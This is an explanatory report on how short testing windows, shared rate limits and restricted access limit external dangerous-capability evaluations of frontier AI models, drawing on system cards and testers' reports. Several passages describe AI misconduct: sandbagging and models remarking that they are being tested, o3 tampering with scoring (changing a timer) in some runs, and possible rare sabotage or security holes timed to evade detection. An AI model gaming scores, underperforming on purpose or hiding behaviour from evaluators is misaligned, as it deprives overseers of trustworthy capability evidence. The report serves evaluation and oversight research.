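# How short testing windows and restricted access limit external tests of AI capabilities

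## External capability testing and the idea of an overload margin

Before releasing one of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, a company usually tests it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding someone through making a pathogen. Many companies also let outside organisations run their own tests. These external testers generally work under an agreement with the developer, with limited time and limited access to the model. Their results influence the release decision and what governments and the public believe about the model, so it matters how thoroughly they could test it.

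Some external testers are private. METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a task a model can complete without human help. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or covertly pursue goals of their own. Irregular specialises in cyberattacks and SecureBio in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites work by all four. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

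These organisations mostly run dangerous capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure how much a model can do in a hazardous field. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Testing a model's safeguards is different. The article in The Star, a syndicated New York Times report, opens with a safeguard test in which four experts in London try to get past a chatbot's refusal to give instructions for making anthrax. A capability evaluation would test whether the instructions were any good.

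Most external tests happen between the end of training and release. When a model is nearly finished, the developer gives testers access to a checkpoint (a version saved during training), and the testing window runs from then until release. The model can still change during that time, so the public may get a slightly different version from the one tested. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a more sophisticated schedule, with further tests during training and again after release, for instance when a developer adds new tools or an outside group publishes a better way of running models as agents. The institute also thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a model as safe.

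### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, which it seldom does when someone simply types in a question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members including the UK and the US, defines it as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after it has been trained", to whatever level the test's purpose requires. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more demanding and refers to the full range of capabilities that people can likely attain. The stricter definition seems right for dangerous capabilities, since the worry is about the most that somebody could get out of the model.

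The easiest method is to change the prompt, by rewording the task or asking the model to break it into steps. Testers can also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a command, read the result and try something else. Some scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise each other's work. Testers can also run a task many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In a comparison of developers' own reports, the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists 12 attempts per hacking challenge for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 10 to 50 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers can also let each attempt run longer by allowing more tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure model use. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) suggested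 spending at least twice as much on computation as a human would cost for the same task.

The remaining methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on questions and answers from the field under test. A tester has fine-tuning access if it may do this on its own data. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testing this version matters because refusals lower a score in much the same way as inability does, and a user who later gets around the refusals will be able to use any capabilities they hid.

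The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* equates the gains from elicitation techniques with those from using five to twenty times as much training compute.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) propose a procedure for deciding how much elicitation is enough. The testers first improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, then run the real ones and read through the failures. Some failures have nothing to do with ability, such as when the scaffold cut off the instructions, the model refused, or it submitted an answer without checking it although most of its token budget was left. The testers fix these problems and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure stands, because the testers should have tried to fix that on the practice tasks. Finally, they declare that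 they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation.

A test's elicitation effort consists of the staff time, computation and kinds of access used in it. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could complete the recommended amount within a month. Under-elicitation occurs when a test applies too little effort and the model scores below what it can do. Scores can also be too high, mainly when testers tune their prompts and scaffolds on the tasks they use for the final score. The usual remedy is to tune on a separate set of tasks.

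### Depths of access

The developer decides which of these methods a tester can use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, drawing on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning access or a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access opens all the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and the gradients (which show how small changes to the network would alter its results), and lets the tester fine-tune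 the model towards any objective. The developer need not hand over the model even for white-box access, since testers can work through an interface while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues list training on a tester's own data as a grey-box method, but their general definition puts fine-tuning under white-box access. They count access to helpful-only models as black-box because the tester still sees only outputs. Of two testers who both report "black-box access", one may therefore have a model that refuses half the tasks while the other has one that refuses none.

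A developer's own staff work without most of these restrictions. They have access to the weights, so they can in principle fine-tune the model, examine its internals and compare checkpoints. They can also ask the people who trained it what was in the training data and how earlier versions scored. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing helpful-only variants, and both companies and Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds and repeated attempts. External testers typically get black-box access, limited technical information and days rather than weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues. Each contract is negotiated individually, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work.

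External testers are also limited by their equipment. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, for harm to learn how dangerous someone could make it. It asked external assessors to review the method but did the training itself, explaining that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments of this size. If that is right, permission to fine-tune the model would not have been enough for the assessors to run equivalent tests.

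### The proof-test analogy

Engineers who certify lifting machinery have a comparable problem. They must show before a machine enters service that it will not fail under the loads its users will put on it, and they do this with a proof test. Under the European Union's machinery directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the tester inspects the machine, loads it with more than its maximum working load, removes the load and inspects the machine again for damage. For powered machinery, the test load is as a general rule 1.25 times the maximum working load, so a powered crane rated for 10 tonnes must hold 12.5 tonnes.

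If a crane rated for 10 tonnes holds 12.5 tonnes in a test, it has shown a margin of 2.5 tonnes over the most its users are supposed to lift. If the tester hangs only 5 tonnes on it and nothing bends, the crane may be sound, but the tester still doesn't know whether it can hold 10.

For an AI model, the load corresponds to elicitation effort, and the rated load corresponds to the effort that users, including malicious ones, will apply after release. The overload margin is the amount by which the testers' effort exceeds that of later users. Failing to find a dangerous capability therefore shows a margin only if the testers tried harder than later users will. Otherwise, their test is equivalent to the 5-tonne test. A positive result needs no margin. If testers find the capability with a week's work and a plain interface, the model has it (barring the overfitting errors described above), and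 more effort could only have made the finding more serious. Limits on time and access therefore mainly make reassuring results less reliable.

An online essay, *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, makes nearly the same argument without the crane analogy. It treats testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model, so their failure to get something dangerous out of it puts an upper limit on the risk only if they have more labour and skill than those people. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined.

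The EU's *Code of Practice* makes a similar comparison but sets a lower bar. Developers who sign it must use elicitation that at least matches both what the relevant misuse actors could manage and the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use. Merely matching these leaves no overload margin, like testing a crane rated for 10 tonnes at exactly 10 tonnes. However, developers must also use state-of-the-art techniques, which may well take them beyond that minimum.

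### Where the analogy is weak

Elicitation effort, unlike a load, cannot be measured by a single number. Suppose a tester makes fifty attempts at every task but has no fine-tuning access, and the developer later sells fine-tuning to its customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The test had an overload margin in attempts but fell short in access, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The rated load is just as hard to define. Malicious users differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for, as the AI Security Institute points out, so a test with a comfortable margin over an amateur may fall well short of what a state laboratory could do. It is also unclear whether to compare the testers with one user or with all users combined. Even if no single user spends as much effort as the testers did, one of many may find a prompt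 that the testers missed.

The load on a model also grows after the test. A crane has a plate showing its maximum working load, and EU law requires larger machines to have a device that warns the driver of an overload and prevents dangerous movements. Developers can cap and monitor the use of a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot stop people from finding better ways to use it. As published prompts and scaffolds improve, the margin shrinks even though the model has not changed. The essay on elicitation notes that no team of testers can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance, which works as long as the developer controls the model and can react. Once the weights are public, a bad result in a later test comes too late for the developer to restrict the model.

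Instead of applying the full overload, testers could apply a moderate effort, estimate how much more a determined user would gain, and add that to the score. METR's protocol does roughly this by adjusting the measured result for the months of further elicitation that others might carry out. METR has also researched how large such a "safety margin" should be. The approach is sensible, and with short windows it may be the only practical one. But the added gain is forecast rather than demonstrated, and METR called its own estimates of this kind very approximate.

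Finally, a model, unlike steel, may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this, and a reasoning trace that never mentions a test does not rule it out. In the worst case the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts and longer token budgets then help little, because the model can hold back every time. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is more promising because the training penalises poor performance, though the essay on elicitation warns that a model might hold back only on a few important tasks that the training never covers. External testers usually cannot fine-tune the model because they have only black-box access, even though fine-tuning would help most against sandbagging.

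## How time and rate limits cap the effort of a test

A crane's proof test comes down to one ratio, since the test load is 1.25 times the maximum working load. The overload margin of a model test can take the same form:

M = effort in the test / effort expected in use

An M above 1 means that the test had a margin. Since effort has no single unit, testers must work out M separately for tokens, staff time and methods. Tokens and staff hours are easy to divide. For example, if a test uses 500 million tokens and a user will use 100 million, M is 5. For methods, testers can count how many of the users' methods they also had, but this count wrongly gives fine-tuning the same weight as a slightly better prompt.

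An external tester's margin follows from the developer's:

external M = internal M × (external effort / internal effort)

Suppose a developer tests at twice the expected use, and an external tester manages a tenth of the developer's effort. The external M is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, or a fifth of the expected use. For a tester with a tenth of the effort to reach an M of 1, the developer would have to test at ten times the expected use.

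Expected use is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. If expected use covers all users together, M in tokens is close to zero for every tester, including the developer. But most users aren't trying to do anything dangerous, so a single determined person or group is a more useful comparison. Such a group can afford many attempts. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt at a hacking task with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 1,000 attempts would cost roughly $10,000.

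### From a rate limit to a number of attempts

In a hypothetical example, a developer caps a connection at 1 million tokens a minute, and four testers share it equally, so each gets 250,000. Runs crash, and the connection sits idle while staff read results, so one tester uses only half of its share, or 125,000 tokens a minute. Over five days, or 7,200 minutes, the tester uses 900 million tokens. If each attempt at a task takes 10 million tokens, that allows 90 attempts. A test with 50 tasks would therefore get an average of fewer than two attempts per task.

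If the same tester had sole use of the connection for 28 days, still at half utilisation, it could use about 20 billion tokens, enough for about 2,000 attempts, or 40 per task. The longer window multiplies the total by 5.6, and the end of sharing multiplies it by 4. A developer could therefore quadruple the size of the test without moving the release date, just by giving the tester its own connection.

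Ten million tokens per attempt is realistic, and perhaps low. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 million and 100 million, depending on the benchmark, and made five attempts at each task. Their data include 71 capture-the-flag challenges with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the cap, these challenges alone would take 17.75 billion tokens. The tester in the example would need 99 days to run them on the shared connection, or 25 days with sole use.

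These limits affect tests of long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The 900 million tokens in the example might not be enough for one attempt at a week-long task. No model AISI tested could complete its simulated attack "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester can make fewer, longer attempts, but 900 million tokens allow only 18 attempts of 50 million each.

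Money is not the obstacle here. Even at $10 each, the 90 attempts would cost $900.

*Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for Anthropic's public service. Reaching any one of them stops the work. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so its teams share them. A request over the limit gets an error message and a waiting time. METR notes that waiting can also ruin an attempt, because something interactive may expire if the agent stalls halfway through it. Rerunning the task then uses more tokens.

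### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were any higher, the chance of all n attempts failing would be less than 5%. The right-hand column below shows the chance that the testers see at least one success if the true rate is 0.3%.

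| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing a success if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 40 | 7% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |

The five-day tester gets slightly fewer than two attempts per task. Even two failures would rule out very little, because a model that succeeds three times out of four would fail both attempts about one time in 16. Forty failures are much stronger evidence, but they are still consistent with a success rate of 7%.

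Whether a success rate of 0.3% matters depends on how often people will try. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that at a success rate of p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to see one success, which is about 333 here. A group of users who make 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers with 40 attempts would most likely have seen no successes. Something similar happens with prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. They often fail on a single try, but with repetition the success rate can climb rapidly towards 100%, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

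Equal effort therefore proves little. After n failures, the testers cannot exclude a success rate at which n further attempts would almost certainly produce a success. To show with 95% confidence that users have at most a 5% chance of succeeding in 1,000 attempts, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts, all of them failures. M, measured in attempts, would have to be 58 rather than 1.25. At 10 million tokens per attempt, testing a single task this way would occupy the example's connection for more than two years, even if the testers had sole use of it.

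Pooling the tasks helps if they all measure much the same ability. Ninety failures spread evenly over 50 tasks put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the average success rate. But a model could average 3% by always succeeding at one task and almost never at the other 49. In a test for a dangerous capability, that one task may be the one that matters.

### Getting more evidence from fewer attempts

A tester can do better than repeating a whole task by dividing it into milestones, starting the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiplying the success rates. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. On their assumptions, those 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task even once in 166 full trials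 is below 1%. Forty failures at the whole task would not have shown this for even one trial, because the success rate could still have been almost 9%.

However, the result depends heavily on the method's assumptions. The figure of 166 holds if every failure sends the model back to the beginning. If the model keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts, each at a single milestone. An agent that saves its work to files seems closer to the second case. The method also assumes that the milestones are the only route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues checked this on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, by comparing milestone estimates with the success rate in 100 full runs. The estimates were good when a run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. But when any run with a correct final answer counted, the estimates were too low, which is the worse error in a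 safety test, and the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten tasks.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, can save far more effort. They let a tester calculate the chance of a particular answer with a single pass through the network, whereas finding a one-in-a-million answer by sampling would take about a million attempts. Jones and colleagues used this method to study requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely each request was to produce a specific harmful answer, transformed the ten highest values, fitted a line to them, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. With 900 requests, they could forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

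This method works best when testers are looking for one known sentence. A hacking task can be solved in many ways, so testers would have to go back to sampling. The forecasts also assume that users draw their requests from the same distribution as the testers, but a real adversary would adapt. External testers usually can't use the method because it needs log-probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access.

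Planning the runs better brings a smaller gain. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports confidence intervals a median of 31% narrower on a coding benchmark for the same number of runs. Because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, this is worth about as much as doubling them, which would not make up for a tenfold loss.

### When attempts are not independent

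All the bounds above for repeated whole attempts assume that the attempts are independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, in which one hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. Passing two milestones is then exactly as likely as passing one, so multiplying the two probabilities gives far too low an answer.

Something similar happens when a tester makes 40 attempts with the same prompt and scaffold. If the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, 40 failures are about as informative as one. The 7% bound may be correct for that prompt and scaffold, but users will use different ones.

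Dependence can also make users less successful than the formula predicts. A success rate of 0.3% could mean that every attempt has a 0.3% chance, or that three users in 1,000 have an approach that always works while the others have no chance. In the second case, one person who repeats the same approach 1,000 times still has only a 0.3% chance of success, while 1,000 people with different approaches have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Variety in later users' approaches may therefore matter more than the number of attempts, and a tester gains more from ten attempts with each of four scaffolds than from 40 with one.

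### Rounds of revision

A short window also limits how much testers can improve the scaffold, because each round of changes depends on the previous one. In the practice stage of METR's elicitation procedure, testers repeat these rounds until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important while new types keep emerging. For example, if the scaffold cuts off the instructions, testers can't see that the model also submits its answers without checking them. They can find out whether the model understands the task only after they fix both problems.

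Suppose that one round of running, reading and revising takes 1.5 working days. A window of 5 working days then allows 3 rounds, and one of 20 working days (the 28 calendar days of the earlier example) allows 13. If every round removed a third of the remaining fixable failures, about 30% would be left after 3 rounds and about 0.5% after 13. The one-third figure is invented, and early rounds probably remove a larger share than later ones, so the real difference may be smaller.

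Extra tokens cannot replace these rounds. With ten times the tokens, the tester can run the truncated instructions ten times as often. Extra staff help somewhat, because they can read more transcripts and try several fixes at once, but they cannot fix a problem that appears only after the next run.

The rounds also use tokens that could go to the final test. If the tester on the shared connection makes 20 practice attempts in each of 3 rounds, it has 30 of its 90 attempts left for 50 tasks.

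Testers have ways around the limit on rounds. They can build and debug a scaffold on an older model before the window opens, then use the window only for what is specific to the new model. The developer can also share its own scaffold, which its staff have already refined over many rounds. METR expected developers to have significantly better agents than the basic ones it published. But a tester who uses the developer's scaffold also inherits the developer's blind spots, and part of the tester's job is to find them.

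Automation may help even more. METR's criteria for an easily fixable failure include that an attentive person without special expertise could spot it, and that GPT-4 could learn to spot it. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4. If they do most of the reading and revising, and a round takes half a day, testers can complete 10 rounds in 5 days. The figures of 3 and 13 therefore depend on how the testers work. Still, Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, testers usually lack the time to build custom scaffolds, adapt their methods or rerun failed tests.

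### Which kinds of effort can replace each other

Tokens are the most flexible kind of effort, but the result of a test still depends on how the tester divides them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the ten short attempts did better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the total had to reach 23 to 30 million tokens, because an agent that has to explore a large body of code makes no progress if every attempt is too short. For some of the newest models, splitting the budget made the result worse even at the largest budgets. A tester who makes many short attempts may therefore report a large number of failures without having tested the model much.

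Staff time and tokens can partly replace each other. If a skilled engineer improves the scaffold, each attempt may be more likely to succeed, so the test needs fewer attempts. A tester with plenty of tokens can try many mediocre prompts instead of working out a good one.

A longer testing window cannot make up for a missing method. METR's "basic elicitation", the step before the loop, includes fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and acting as an agent, so a tester without fine-tuning access can't complete it. If safety training leaves a model with a one-in-a-million chance of cooperating on a dangerous task on each attempt, two thousand attempts have a 0.2% chance of revealing that it can do the task, while a little fine-tuning might reveal it on the first attempt.

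Testers who cannot fine-tune a model have partial substitutes. A helpful-only model solves the problem of refusals, and Jones and colleagues found that repeating a request the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions. Some threats also do not involve fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the weights secure and sells no fine-tuning, outside users cannot fine-tune the model either, and the tester's M for methods may be close to 1 without it. METR would include fine-tuning if someone might steal the weights, the developer might publish them, or the developer's employees could modify the model.

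The lowest of the three ratios is a better guide than their average. A tester with five times the users' tokens and twice their staff time still lacks a comfortable margin if it has no access to a method that the users will have. The lowest ratio is somewhat too pessimistic, though, where a substitute exists for what the tester lacks.

### When a tenfold loss of effort costs little

Cutting a test from 40 attempts to 4 sometimes loses little information. If the model succeeds at a task half the time, four attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. A few attempts are also enough if the only concern is reliable performance. Five failures in five attempts suggest that the model succeeds less than half the time, which may settle whether it could run a long operation unaided, but they are very weak evidence about whether a user who kept trying could get one success.

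The loss also matters less if extra effort brings little gain. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained only 0.3 points. On hacking tasks, however, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same amount to the success rate, so a tenfold cut loses the gain from more than three doublings. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens per attempt, as in the earlier example, would have missed all of those successes.

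When limits reduce the number of attempts at each task, the effect on the score depends on how many very hard tasks the test contains. The chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many tasks falls much more slowly, as a power law, because some tasks have tiny success rates. In the notation of *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k^(−α) when k is large. A tenfold cut in attempts therefore doubles the unsolved share if α is 0.3 and multiplies it by ten if α is 1. If only 1% of the tasks would have remained unsolved with the full number of attempts, a doubling to 2% is barely noticeable.

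Testers can find out which situation they are in without further runs by plotting their existing successes against the tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if the success rate rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models they examined on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because a poor scaffold can also stop a model from benefiting from more tokens, and the testers would have to revise the scaffold again to tell the difference.

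## Testing windows that external testers have reported

The examples above used invented windows of 5 and 28 days. Figures for real windows are hard to collect because developers and testers disclose them irregularly. Most come from system cards, the long technical reports that developers publish with new models. A few come from testers' posts or from unnamed people who talked to journalists.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for later models

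In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its new models from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly (2025). They had six months to test GPT-4 before its release, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months. With newer models they sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One person testing o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released, complained that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. The sources attributed the shorter tests to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

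The two months are the most useful figure here because, taken at face value, they mean that a one-week test of GPT-4 would have missed capabilities that worried the people who eventually found them. How far this applies to later models depends on why the testers needed so long. They had few ready-made tests for dangerous capabilities, so they probably spent part of the two months deciding what to look for. Testers today already have task sets, scaffolds and a list of concerns to check, and might find the same capabilities in days.

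The eight sources included both employees and outsiders, so it is unclear how much the cut affected external testers. This matters because an external tester's margin depends on the tester's share of the developer's effort. If OpenAI shortened both windows in the same proportion, the outsiders' share stayed the same, but everyone's margin over later users shrank. OpenAI's own safety staff also seem to have been short of time. Windows Central mentions a separate report that the company sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

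OpenAI (2025), however, wrote in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, that it had run automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, and then a final automated sweep of the versions it meant to launch. If so, the days before release were only the last part of a longer testing process. This is a reasonable defence of the internal tests, but a weaker one of the external tests, because external testers often get the model near the end and can't rerun everything when a new checkpoint arrives.

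Late changes to a model can be large. The system card for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives hacking test results for a near-final version and the final one (OpenAI, 2024). With 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final version solved 26.7% of those at high-school level and 2.5% of those at professional level. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at college level, and OpenAI still rated the cybersecurity risk as low. But a tester who had tested only the near-final version would have reported a professional-level score about a third as high as the final version's.

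### METR's windows at OpenAI

METR's tests of OpenAI's models have the best-documented dates. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before OpenAI published the system card. METR therefore had 14 days with the early version but only 6 with o1-preview itself.

In METR's first tests, which used a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from their environment, and o1-preview did worse than public models. Yet both seemed better than public models at making plans, giving advice and writing code in a single step. METR therefore built a scaffold in which the two models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude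 3.5 Sonnet, in METR's standard scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

On its scores alone, o1-preview looked no more capable than a model that was already public, but METR declined to put an upper bound on its abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong. METR thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations, and that more computation per task or a small amount of fine-tuning would produce better results, so the test was unfinished by METR's own elicitation guidelines.

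Slow responses from OpenAI's interface also made the comparison between the adapted agent and the best public model imprecise. The agent made non-trivial progress on two of seven tasks drawn from AI research, and did somewhat worse than the public model.

OpenAI's external red teamers, experts who probe a model for risks in their own fields, had about six weeks with the same family of models. They tested various snapshots from early August to mid-September. Apollo Research used basic agents and what the system card calls "modest capability elicitation effort" to test how capable the models were of scheming. It believed that o1-preview could not scheme in a way that led to catastrophe, but said its tests were not designed to rule this out definitively.

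The American and British government institutes, US AISI (later renamed CAISI) and UK AISI, tested the full o1 together in December 2024. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) has separate sections on the further work that each institute's software and AI development tests still needed. They had also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, during "a limited period of pre-deployment access" (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*).

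METR's next dated window was shorter. According to the system card for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, METR had an earlier checkpoint of the model for 7 days (OpenAI, 2025). METR ran what the card calls "quick experiments" in a scaffold optimised for o1, a different kind of model. The checkpoint scored between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also did no new human red teaming for this release and reused prompts from attacks on earlier models.

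Having only a week for testing was less of a problem with GPT-4.5 than it would have been with o1-preview. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, and the model did worse than earlier OpenAI releases on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results with METR and explained how to read them. METR's scores matched these results, which made METR more confident in its findings. METR called checking developers' results a promising direction for external testing. Such a check can show that a developer reported its results correctly, and it takes far less time than a full evaluation. But if the developer and METR both used too little elicitation, their scores could agree and both be too low.

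Two months later, METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, again on earlier checkpoints. It found that o3 could do more than any public model and more than earlier trends had predicted. The model also cheated in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by changing the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but warned that such behavior might not be visible in the model's outputs.

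These 15 days are compatible with the complaints in the Financial Times about having only "days". OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, so some assessors could have had weeks with the checkpoints and only days with the launch candidates. Or METR may have had more time than others.

The system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both warn, in identical words, that tests of a fully trained model allow outsiders to give only "limited safety assurances". Both cards suggest testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known gaps in elicitation. A longer window before release would help testers account for elicitation gaps and perhaps test for sandbagging, but it would come too late for testing during development.

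### Days of access to Claude Opus 4.6

The shortest stated window was three working days, which the UK's AISI spent testing an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published AISI's summary in the model's system card. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and found no sabotage. It cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed representative of the final model too, which the o1-preview figures show is worth checking.

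Apollo Research received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic ask readers not to take the test as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

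Apollo withheld a verdict, treating its few days of testing as too limited to support one. A tester with a deadline and an agreement to protect could easily have written only "we found no egregious misalignment". More days with the same tests would not have solved the problem, because Apollo needed time to invent new ones.

The two testers also disagreed about how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated. AISI found that it did so in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models, while Apollo reported high levels. The difference may come from the checkpoints or the test scenarios. With more time, the testers could have exchanged scenarios and found out which.

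Anthropic's own staff had far more opportunity to revise their tests. In their main audit, they ran about 2,400 automated investigations per model. In follow-up audits, they launched twenty automated investigators at once, had a model read the findings and propose twenty new directions, and repeated this about fifty times. At the 1.5 working days per round assumed in the previous section, fifty rounds would have taken 75 working days. External testers can automate their work in the same way, and Anthropic has released a similar tool, Petri, as open-source software, but testers would still need enough access to run it.

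Even this much testing is small compared with ordinary use. In the system card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic noted that a model could insert a security hole into one in a million pieces of code and never do so before release. The main audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries. If all of them had been requests for code, the chance of seeing such an event at least once would have been about 10%. Anthropic was somewhat reassured by another test, in which no model could reliably time a rare action to avoid detection in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 uses. Developers and external testers both face this limit on detecting rare behavior, and no realistic testing window would remove it.

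### Reports from 2026

In July 2026 several testers described much the same situation as the Financial Times had a year earlier. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some of them had far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers also often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly hit its cap, so they could not finish large or thorough evaluations before release.

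Anthropic declined to give AISI any window to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relies on another Financial Times article. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1, but without some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5.1 from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Capability testers would therefore most want to test Mythos 5.1.

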